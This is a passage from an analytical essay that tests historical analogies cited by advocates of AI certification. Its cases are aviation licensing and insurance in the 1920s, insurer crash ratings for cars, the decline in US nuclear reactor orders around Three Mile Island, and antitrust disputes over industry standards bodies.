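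The Air Commerce Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and their major components, and investigate accidents, according to *First Pilots License*, from the FAA, today's aviation regulator. He also had to foster air commerce, establish airways, run the lights and other navigation aids along them, and arrange research to improve those aids. The Act left airports to others. Hoover set up an Aeronautics Branch for this work, led by MacCracken. The branch certified its first aircraft design, a three-seat biplane called the Buhl Airster, on 29 March 1927, according to the FAA's *Photo Album*. Eight days later, MacCracken received the first pilot's license, after Orville Wright had declined it.

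### Insurance after 1926

Insurers returned to the aviation market at about the time Congress passed the law. The Independence Companies of Philadelphia began offering full coverage in 1926, and two more groups entered the market in 1928, one of them made up of eight established insurers. Sweeney's account allows a rough comparison of the terms.

| | 1919 to 1921 | 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers willing to cover the plane itself | An association that soon fell apart | Several competing groups |
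| Where the plane could fly | Often only within gliding distance of its field | Usually anywhere in the United States |
| How insurers judged a pilot | One by one, with some requiring 40 hours of solo flying | By federal license, then one by one |
| Rates | Rising | Falling |

Federal licenses served part of the purpose intended for the laboratory's registrations. A transport pilot now needed 200 hours of flying and had to pass a federal examination, which Sweeney said gave underwriters "something of a basis". Underwriters were not completely satisfied, and one might accept a pilot for a three-engined Fokker but reject him for a three-engined Ford until he had some experience with it.

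Licenses had a more direct effect on passengers' life insurance. Newer policies often excluded deaths in aircraft. As far as Sweeney knew, the exclusion did not apply to fare-paying passengers on a regular airway if an incorporated company ran the flight on a schedule with a licensed pilot and plane. Travelers with families to support therefore had a reason to prefer airlines with licensed pilots and planes, whether or not the licenses made flights safer.

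The lower rates are weaker evidence for the law. Sweeney connects them with the arrival of new competitors, and says underwriters set almost all aviation rates by "pure judgment" because they had so few statistics. Engines had also changed, and insurers preferred the newer air-cooled ones, which had less plumbing to fail and which some underwriters expected to last about twice as long as water-cooled engines. Insurance was still expensive for many operators. Harry Guggenheim, whose family's fund paid for aviation research, called the rates "almost prohibitive" in a newspaper report, *Flying Insurance Is Now Being Studied*, and blamed a lack of organized information about the risks.

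The Aeronautics Branch could have supplied some of that information, but at first it kept the findings of its accident investigations secret. Early airline passengers could find out that a pilot had a license, but not what federal investigators had learned about crashes. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how pressure from newspapers and politicians began to build in late 1928 and eventually made the Branch publish its findings.

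### Airmail, Lindbergh and better planes

Sweeney reported in 1928 that, compared with 1925, manufacturers were building four times as many airplanes, planes were flying five times as many miles, and there were five times as many airports and twice as many miles of airway. Planes flew 6.5 million miles in 1921 and 225 million in 1930, though the 1930 total, from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce's *The Aircraft Year Book for 1931* (1931), may include military flying.

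Part of this growth came before the law could have had any effect, since Sweeney counts from 1925 and the Branch issued its first certificates in 1927. The *Twelfth Annual Report* of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the federal aviation research body, covers the year to June 1926 and already found that America led the world in private ownership and operation of aircraft. The official series for scheduled domestic traffic, listed in Cambridge University Press' *Air, Series Df1112-1245*, begins only in 1926, so it cannot show how fast passenger numbers were rising before the Act.

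The Kelly Act of 1925 is at least as good an explanation for the growth. It let private companies carry the mail under government contracts, which gave them income that did not depend on passengers. Downs writes that the act drew big business into aviation and made some kind of federal regulation inevitable. On this account, the prospect of a larger industry helped bring about certification, rather than certification causing the industry to grow.

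When the Post Office cut the airmail rate to five cents an ounce in August 1928, mail volume rose so much that nearly all the mail carriers had to turn away the few passengers they had been taking. At that point, passenger traffic was limited by the space in the airlines' planes rather than by people's willingness to fly.

Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in May 1927, less than two months after the first federal aircraft certificate was issued. Any change in the public's attitude to flying that year could have come from either event, and the flight was much more famous. Investors were also eager to put money into aviation, and their money helped companies buy planes before they had many paying passengers. Sweeney thought much of the rise in aviation shares was speculative, though he saw sound reasons for some of it.

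The planes also improved. Downs says stocks of wartime aircraft were running out by 1925, just as manufacturers introduced safer designs and lighter, more powerful engines. In 1928, buyers struggled to get early delivery of a twelve-passenger Fokker, which cost $60,000. Airlines could now offer a service that the gypsy fliers' old military trainers could not have provided under any system of certification.

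### Too small a market in 1921

The laboratory's scheme faded and the federal one lasted, but they operated under different conditions, so their outcomes are weak evidence about whether certification has to be compulsory. In 1921 there were few planes, most of them cheap, and insurers lost so much money on them that they left the market. After that, no one required the laboratory's mark. By 1928 there were airmail contracts, expensive airliners and several insurers competing to cover them. A private mark might have done much better in that market, particularly if those insurers had required it.

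The small market does not fully explain why the laboratory issued so few certificates. The established companies had about 600 planes in 1922, along with repair shops, regular inspections and skilled pilots. Most of them could presumably have earned an airworthiness certificate, which would have helped them stand out from the gypsy fliers if nervous customers had been looking for a sign of safety. Yet the laboratory issued only 11 certificates to owners of any kind. Perhaps few passengers had heard of the certificate, or perhaps it cost too much, but its failure suggests that the companies did not expect it to bring in much business.

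Compulsory licensing clearly covered more of the industry, since an airline that crossed state lines had to have licensed planes and pilots. But Sweeney warned in 1928 that a plane used only within one state needed only an identification number, which passengers could easily mistake for proof of inspection. Some of the rides most like those the gypsy fliers had sold therefore stayed outside the federal system. Sales records for those rides and for similar rides in licensed planes nearby would be better evidence of how much passengers valued a license than the growth of the whole industry is.

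## Cars and nuclear power: two examples advocates cite

Advocates of AI certification credit an insurers' institute with helping to create the modern car industry. The institute opened in 1959, but Americans already had 22 million registered motor vehicles in 1926. The same advocates cite nuclear power as a warning, because they think accidents stopped its growth for a generation. Both claims depend on the order of events, which is fairly easy to check with yearly figures for cars and reactors.

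### Mass ownership before crash tests

The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) counts cars, trucks and buses together.

| Year | Registered vehicles (millions) | Multiple of the figure ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.008 | |
| 1910 | 0.47 | 59 |
| 1920 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 1930 | 26.7 | 2.9 |
| 1940 | 32.5 | 1.2 |
| 1950 | 49.2 | 1.5 |
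| 1960 | 73.9 | 1.5 |
| 1970 | 108.4 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | 155.8 | 1.4 |
| 1990 | 188.8 | 1.2 |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) opened in 1959, when Americans had registered 71 million vehicles. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three associations representing 80% of the US car insurance market founded it to support other organizations' work on road safety. Federal law required seat belts in new cars from 1968. In 1969 the institute became a research body under William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first federal highway safety chief. It published its first crash ratings in 1995, when Americans had registered more than 200 million vehicles.

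Goldman's claim that insurers' crash tests created the car industry therefore cannot be right. Registrations grew by about half in the 1950s and by slightly less in the 1960s, so neither the institute's founding nor the first federal standards visibly sped or slowed growth. Between 1900 and 1995 registrations fell in only eight years, all during war, depression or recession. Fear of crashes may have kept some people from driving, but too few to show up in the totals.

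Trout and colleagues partly credit the institute for the 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute may well have contributed, since it lobbied for airbags for decades, but its crash ratings existed for only the last six years of the century and can explain very little of the drop.

### What the ratings changed

Ratings have had a much larger effect on how makers build cars. The institute's tests differ from the certification Underwriters Laboratories sold because insurers fund them and the institute publishes bad results as well as good ones. A maker can still sell a car with a poor rating, but buyers can look up the rating.

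In 2012 the institute introduced a test for crashes in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or a pole. A quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier often misses the main frame rails, so the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet take most of the force. Engineers look at how far the structure has pushed into the driver's space, what the instruments in a dummy recorded, and how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

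About 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By 2023, virtually every car the institute tested earned a good rating. Makers had reinforced the footwell and the cage around the occupants, and had adjusted belts and airbags. However, IIHS (2025) reports that some makers strengthened only the driver's side, the only side the institute then tested. The institute added a passenger-side test in 2017 to make them strengthen that side too.

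These lopsided cars are unusually good evidence that the test caused the redesign. If makers had been improving their cars in general, or following some other rule, they would have had little reason to leave the passenger's side weaker.

The effect on deaths is smaller and less certain. The institute's researchers compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and the driver's age and sex. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable but only 5% for cars rated marginal, so more than half of the benefit seems to have come with the step from marginal to acceptable. Crash records don't identify corner crashes, so the comparison includes many frontal crashes in which the new designs did little to help, and the benefit in corner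 crashes alone is probably larger. But cars rated good may also have been safer in ways the test didn't measure.

Other tests show bigger differences. Among cars with side airbags, drivers of those with a good side-impact rating had a 70% lower risk of death in a left-side crash, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011).

The institute also estimates that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024 (IIHS 2026). Its researchers compared death rates in cars rated good and cars rated worse, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had never risen. This assumes that without the ratings, carmakers would have made no progress on these crashes in up to 29 years. Federal regulators were also running crash tests, and they later adopted a roof-strength standard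 much like the institute's, so the true figure is probably lower, though still likely in the thousands.

The institute may have sped up adoption in one case, although of a safety device rather than of cars. In 2013 it began rating automatic emergency braking, then a rare and optional extra. Two years later it and the federal road safety agency announced that ten carmakers had promised to make it standard, and others joined until the promise covered more than 99% of the US market. The ratings and the promise came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed to adoption.

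### Ford, Volvo and whether safety sells

Car makers have argued since the 1950s about whether buyers will pay for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), an essay in favor of rewarding safe AI companies, describes the two best-known cases. In 1956 Ford advertised a package of safety features called Lifeguard and offered seat belts for $9 extra. Robert McNamara, then a Ford executive, championed the campaign. It gave Ford no competitive edge, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

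Three years later Volvo fitted three-point belts as standard and let its competitors use the design. Arbel considers this a gamble that succeeded, because Volvo became one of the most recognized car brands in the world.

Neither story is strong evidence, since Arbel gives no sales figures for either company. Ford might have struggled with any campaign in 1956, because the whole market had cooled. The number of registered cars rose by only 2.1 million that year, compared with 3.7 million in 1955. Volvo's reputation grew over decades, during which it did many things besides fit belts. Because Volvo let other carmakers use its belt design for free, the belt could not set its cars apart for long.

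Both stories could be true. Some buyers may have cared enough about safety to choose a Volvo, while most cared more about style, price or power. A family that bought a Volvo for its better belts would usually have bought another car otherwise, so even a clear success for Volvo would be little evidence of whether safety made car ownership spread. Both companies also advertised their own safety features, without an outside certifier.

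### Reactor orders before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator mistakes caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to lose its cooling water and partly melt. People nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than they normally get in two days, and federal investigators found no injuries. The accident still caused panic in the area and enormous news coverage, and no US company started building a new reactor for about thirty years.

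But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors well before 1979, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
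| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

In the four years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. They had already postponed about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 (about 43%) came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) give a similar figure of 40% and warn against attributing the industry's decline to Three Mile Island.

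Slower growth in electricity demand was probably the largest cause of the early decline. Until 1972 utilities expected peak demand to grow by 7% a year or more. The oil embargo of 1973 then raised fuel prices and slowed the economy. A utility with 100 power stations would need to add 97 over ten years if demand grew by 7% a year, but only 34 if it grew by 3%. Koomey and Hultman point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that by 1975 American utilities had 35% more capacity than peak demand, when they normally aimed for 15 to 20%.

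The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examines why utilities cancelled 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982. Many utilities gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Units |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| State refused permission | 6 |

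The utilities had some reason to blame things outside their control, because state commissions let them recover the cost of an abandoned plant from customers only if they had spent the money prudently. But the study found their answers broadly consistent with national data on demand and finance. It also found that utilities cited most of the reasons about equally often throughout the period. If the accident had been the main cause of the later cancellations, utilities should have cited regulation much more often after 1979.

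Safety concerns, along with weak demand, were already contributing to nuclear power's decline by the mid-1970s. Inspectors found unexpected problems in working reactors throughout the decade, and correcting them made new plants slower and more expensive to build. A fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and in 1976 California barred most new reactors until the industry had solved its waste problem. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 added to these concerns.

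### How much the accident added

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the strongest estimate of the accident's effect in a working paper, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. They use synthetic control, which combines other countries into a hypothetical United States whose reactor construction matches the real one's before 1979, and attribute any later gap between the two to the accident.

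This seems far too high. If utilities had completed every reactor they cancelled from 1979 on, the country would have gained 71. The other 129 would have had to come from new orders, though utilities had placed only 13 in four years. The method also attributes to the accident the effects of anything else that happened to American utilities around the same time. In 1978, for example, Congress passed a law that let independent companies compete to supply electricity. Investors in those companies had to bear the risk of cost overruns, which utilities' customers had borne before.

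Poberejsky and Gex make a better point about reactors already under construction. They count 32 that utilities abandoned partway through building between 1980 and 1984, compared with 3 before the accident. Part of this increase was inevitable, because utilities had first cancelled the plants they hadn't started building, and by 1980 none of those were left. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing to fund ten years of construction. Still, regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months after the accident and required new evacuation plans, and each month of delay added interest to the debt on a half-finished plant. The accident probably led utilities to abandon some reactors that would otherwise have opened.

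Koomey and Hultman agree that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs and delayed some plants. They think that demand, interest rates and the industry's other problems together had a larger effect on new orders, and note that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* disagrees, dating the start of America's turn away from nuclear power to the accident, but the order figures do not support that date.

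Whether growth stopped also depends on how one measures adoption. The United States had 69 working reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from 11% to 19%. Utilities had ordered all of these reactors by 1973, since they later cancelled every order they placed after that. A count of working reactors therefore shows growth for a decade after the Three Mile Island accident but does not reflect the collapse in orders.

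### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

After the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant every couple of years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential but tells the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

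The companies had reasons to be strict with each other. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, makes every operator pay an extra premium after a major accident at anyone's plant. Reddy, in an essay on insurance for AI, argues that this gave each company a stake in the others' safety. They also had good reason to think a second meltdown anywhere would hurt them all. Underwriters Laboratories' customers had no such stake in each other's safety, since one maker's faulty lamp cost its competitors nothing and might even win them business.

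The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could close a plant, but INPO could not. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company, shut down all five of its working reactors under regulatory pressure. Four restarted between 1988 and 1995, and the fifth was still closed in 2003. INPO had existed for almost six years by 1985, so pressure from other utilities had evidently not been enough to prevent the shutdowns.

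American reactors became much more productive. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of the maximum it could generate. It fell from 64.5% in 1978 to 54.4% in 1983, then rose to 66% in 1990, 77.4% in 1995 and 90.3% in 2002. In 2002, 104 reactors generated 35% more electricity than 112 had in 1990.

It is unclear how much of this improvement to credit to INPO. The capacity factor in 1987 was still below its 1978 level, so any effect took at least eight years to show. Research cited by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang found that competition between electricity companies made plants more efficient from the late 1990s, but well over half of the improvement since 1987 came before 1996. Operators also permanently closed 13 reactors between 1989 and 1998, which raised the average if these were the weaker ones. INPO inspected the whole industry,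 so there are no similar American plants outside its program for comparison. A high capacity factor also shows only that a plant rarely stops, which usually goes with good maintenance but is not a direct measure of safety.

Better-run plants did not bring new orders. Utilities ordered no reactors between 1979 and 2003, even once the existing ones were running at 90% of capacity. In 1989 the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, said utilities were staying away because of higher costs and strong public opposition. The Office of Technology Assessment, another adviser to Congress, had already described nuclear power as an option "no electric utility would seriously consider".

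INPO could do little about either problem. Running existing reactors well does not make new ones cheaper to build, and INPO's grades could not reassure voters or investors, who never saw them. Keeping the grades confidential probably made plant managers more candid with inspectors, but it meant INPO could build public trust only indirectly, by helping to prevent accidents. INPO may have helped keep existing reactors open in this way, which would have benefited nuclear power even without new orders.

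### When accidents set a technology back

Evidence from other countries supports the advocates' premise more than the American order figures do. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) examined reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. It found that Three Mile Island had no negative effect on construction worldwide, but that the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union did, though the effect wore off after ten to thirty years in some groups of countries. An earlier study by Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei reviews, found a significant effect for both accidents. Csereklyei also found that interest rates and inflation had no significant effect, which somewhat weakens the case that expensive borrowing was to blame.

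Governments reacted differently to nuclear accidents. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but then let companies finish and fuel new reactors. Italy closed all four of its plants after a referendum in 1987. Finland halted construction after Chernobyl and was building again by 2005.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that nuclear power's growth slowed after Chernobyl mainly in democracies, and they think competing industries contributed. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians after the accident, and those donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. This may explain part of what happened in Europe, but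 it explains less of the American decline because US orders had stopped eight years before Chernobyl.

The contrast with steamboats suggests that an accident is most likely to do lasting damage when many people can block a technology and its buyers have an alternative. Travel on the western rivers kept growing after explosions that killed far more people than Three Mile Island did, because each passenger could decide whether to board and few had a better way to travel. A reactor needs permission from regulators, approval from state commissions and about ten years of financing, so frightened voters and commercial rivals have many chances to stop it. Utilities could also burn coal. In an industry like that, an accident can slow adoption even if most customers never think about where their electricity comes from.

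Accidents can set some technologies back, although Three Mile Island is a weaker example of this than Chernobyl. This supports certification only if certifiers can prevent such accidents. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island had a full federal operating license, and the Chernobyl reactor was in the Soviet Union, where no American insurer or inspector could have overseen it.

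## Products shut out or held back by standards committees

Carmakers can still sell a car that gets a bad crash rating from insurers. Committees that write product standards and fire codes often have more power than those insurers, because inspectors, insurers and suppliers may reject any product the committee has not approved. Many committee members work for companies that compete with the products they judge. This is partly unavoidable, since few other people know enough about boilers or wiring to write good rules for them.

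In four American disputes, newcomers accused established companies of misusing standards or resisting better ones. Three of the disputes reached the Supreme Court, and a federal agency spent 22 years on the fourth.

### A gas burner without a seal

In the 1950s the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities, ran laboratories that tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, twice submitted a ceramic burner for heating houses and failed to get the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members. The company said its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and just as durable, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961).

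Radiant Burners alleged that two utilities, Peoples and Northern, refused to supply gas to any burner the association had not approved, so homeowners they served could not use a burner without the seal. Its amended complaint (Radiant Burners, 1958) added that both utilities and some competing burner makers had representatives on the association's deciding committee. It also claimed that the laboratories had no fixed, objective standards, so the committee could fail a burner for any reason.

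No court had tested these claims when the case reached the Supreme Court, because the trial judge had dismissed it at the outset. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, finding no allegation that Americans were buying noticeably fewer gas burners or that the public had lost a superior product. The Supreme Court reversed in January 1961, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas was the kind of restraint antitrust law forbids, regardless of the burner's merits. The ruling allowed the company to pursue its suit but did not establish that its claims were true.

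The appeals court's reasoning was poor antitrust law, but it is useful for understanding adoption. A family that could not get gas for a Radiant burner could buy an approved burner instead, so gas heating probably spread about as fast as it would have otherwise. If the company was right about its product, these families lost some safety and efficiency.

The utilities may also have had a good reason to insist on approval, since a faulty gas burner can injure neighbors who had no say in buying it. But making the gas supply depend on the seal gave the committee far more power than Underwriters Laboratories had over electric irons in the 1920s, when anyone could plug in an unlisted iron.

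### A letter about a boiler part

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code requires heating boilers to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel before the water gets dangerously low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for cutoffs for decades, according to Justice Blackmun in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). Its device used a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch.

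In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling a fixed probe that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell below the probe. Water in a working boiler surges and bubbles, so it could briefly uncover the probe while the boiler still held plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to prevent needless shutdowns. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel's probe.

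John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who was an executive vice president of the boiler insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff routinely passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He avoided showing the reply to the whole subcommittee by calling it an "unofficial communication". An ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy and sent it on the society's stationery.

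The reply warned that, with a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. But an installer could prevent this by mounting the probe higher, for instance half an inch above the limit if the water could fall half an inch during the delay. McDonnell & Miller nevertheless told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's cutoff failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James was by then chairman of the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but also confirmed the intent of the original reply and added a warning James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that the society's officials had acted properly. The committee never discovered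 James's part in the first letter, and his role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold everything it owned, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. A jury found against ASME, and the trial court awarded about $7.5 million. An appeals court considered the award excessive and sent it back for recalculation. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five justices ruled that a standards body is liable when its volunteers misuse its name, even if it gains nothing. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that such damages could cripple nonprofit associations.

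In this case, an insurer's executive was not a fair judge of a new design, even though insurers had a financial reason to want strict boiler inspection. International Telephone and Telegraph, which held a controlling interest in Hartford, bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

The letter may have been part of a longer effort to influence code committees. In 1973 an executive who wanted McDonnell & Miller to keep James praised his skill at getting the committees to "legislate" in favor of its products, and said this strategy had helped the company win more than 70% of the market. He may have exaggerated to help his colleague.

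ASME's code required boilers to have some kind of cutoff, so it probably increased the number that had one. Misuse of the code reduced the choice of cutoffs, and the company that offered the alternative went out of business. Blackmun gives no sales figures for probes, so it is unclear how long this delayed their use.

### Steel conduit and 230 new members

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls and floors. In 1980 almost all conduit was steel, which the National Electrical Code allowed. Indian Head, a manufacturer, began to offer conduit made of polyvinyl chloride, a plastic, which it claimed was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit. But there was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

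Indian Head asked the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 edition. One of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt or reject it.

According to Justice Brennan's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Allied Tube*, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its meeting, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director and employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow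 the meeting.

The members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Assuming all 230 of the steel companies' recruits voted against it, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. Indian Head appealed to the association's directors, who decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

A jury later found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but had also subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought that lobbying a private code body deserved the same protection as lobbying a legislature. An appeals court reversed his ruling, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes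 to two. Justice Brennan wrote that antitrust law permits rival companies to set standards together only on the understanding that they do so in a nonpartisan way.

The next edition, in 1984, allowed plastic conduit in buildings less than three stories high. This suggests that both sides were partly right, since the fume problem chiefly concerned tall buildings. If the 1981 edition had contained the same limit, small buildings could have used plastic conduit up to three years earlier.

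The $3.8 million in damages reflects only part of the delay. It covered profits lost because buyers were reluctant to use a product left out of the code, but not sales lost because governments wrote the 1981 code into law. Those laws probably caused most of the harm to competition. The vote slowed the adoption of a cheaper material. Builders used steel instead and homes still got electricity, so there is no reason to think the vote noticeably slowed the adoption of electrical wiring.

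### A saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw's blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* dates SawStop, a safety system for these saws, to 1999. SawStop sends an electrical signal through the blade. If a hand touches the blade, the signal changes and triggers a brake that stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

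Staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household products, tested the system by moving a rubber probe into the blade at one meter per second. The blade cut the probe 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters deep, the commission reported in the Federal Register (2023). Finger cuts less than 4 millimeters deep generally heal without complications.

In April 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop asked the commission to require this kind of protection on table saws. Saws with it went on sale in 2004. From January 2010, UL's voluntary standard for table saws required an improved blade guard and a riving knife, a curved plate that keeps the two halves of the wood from pinching the blade. The standard did not require a system that detects skin.

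Users often remove the guard to see the cut better or to make cuts it blocks. The Power Tool Institute, which represents saw makers, analyzed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. About 35% involved saws with the newer guard, and more than half of those saws' users had removed it before the accident. The commission's injury estimates hardly changed after 2010.

| Year | Blade injuries treated in emergency rooms | Table saws in use (millions) | Injuries per 10,000 saws |
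|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 8.7 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 8.3 | 37.2 |
| 2017 | 31,300 | 8.2 | 38.1 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 8.8 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 10.0 | 29.9 |

Neither the number nor the rate of injuries shows a statistically significant trend. The rate was lower in 2021 partly because of a large increase in the estimated number of saws, and the rates don't account for how often people used the saws.

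A separate commission study of injuries in 2017 seems to contradict this. It found that saws without the newer guard were about seven times as likely to injure someone. If the guard accounted for that entire difference, replacing half the old saws would have cut injuries per saw by about 43%. Yet injuries per saw did not fall that much even when newer saws became the majority. People who bought the newer saws may have been more careful to begin with. Also, about a fifth of the injuries in the study involved saws whose guard type was unknown.

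In 2015 and 2016, UL held ballots on adding a skin-detection requirement to its standards. The proposal limited cuts to 4 millimeters at one meter per second and let makers choose the method. The commission's staff supported it, but both ballots failed. In 2017 UL published the test as an optional recommended practice and told the commission that the technology would further reduce injuries.

The standard never kept SawStop off the market, so this case differs from the gas burner and the conduit. But saws could meet the standard with or without the SawStop system, so shoppers could not use compliance to tell whether a saw had it.

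Weak voluntary standards can also help prevent strict mandatory ones. By law, the commission cannot issue a rule if makers widely follow a voluntary standard that adequately reduces the risk. The saw makers argue in the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that voluntary standards are working. This is partly a claim about injuries, but the law would have barred the rule if the commission had accepted it.

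### Higher prices and SawStop's patents

The commission proposed a mandatory rule in 2017 and a revised version in November 2023. Saws would have to limit the cut to 3.5 millimeters in a test like the one its staff had run. The commission estimated that about 49,000 people a year needed medical treatment for blade injuries, including those who went to a doctor's office. About 9% of the injuries were amputations. The commission estimated the rule's net benefits at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

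The saw makers' objection to the cost was reasonable. In 2023 the cheapest ordinary table saw sold for around $130, and the cheapest SawStop for $900. The commission expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more, and sales to fall. It acknowledged that some people might keep using old saws or turn to other tools, which could be more dangerous. Most of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal opposed it, including some from SawStop owners who thought buyers should decide for themselves.

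The other main objection concerned patents. In 2015 SawStop asked the US International Trade Commission to block a competing saw from Bosch, which used a small explosive charge to drop the blade. The commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and barred imports of the saw in January 2017. Four months later, the CPSC proposed to require the kind of protection that SawStop sold. SawStop, which had asked for the rule, might therefore have been able to charge its competitors for permission to comply with it.

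By 2023 this danger had diminished but not disappeared. Two of SawStop's patents had expired. Felder, another manufacturer, had developed a system that senses an approaching hand and uses electromagnets to pull the blade down, but sold it only on a saw costing more than $25,000. The CPSC proposed giving makers three years to comply, partly to let them develop alternatives. It could not make SawStop license its patents. At a commission hearing in February 2024, SawStop promised to give up one important patent if the rule took effect.

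Other agencies also had doubts. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, called the commission's analysis of small businesses deficient. The office had earlier suggested letting makers keep selling ordinary saws if they also sold one with skin detection. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, recommended rolling back the proposal, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

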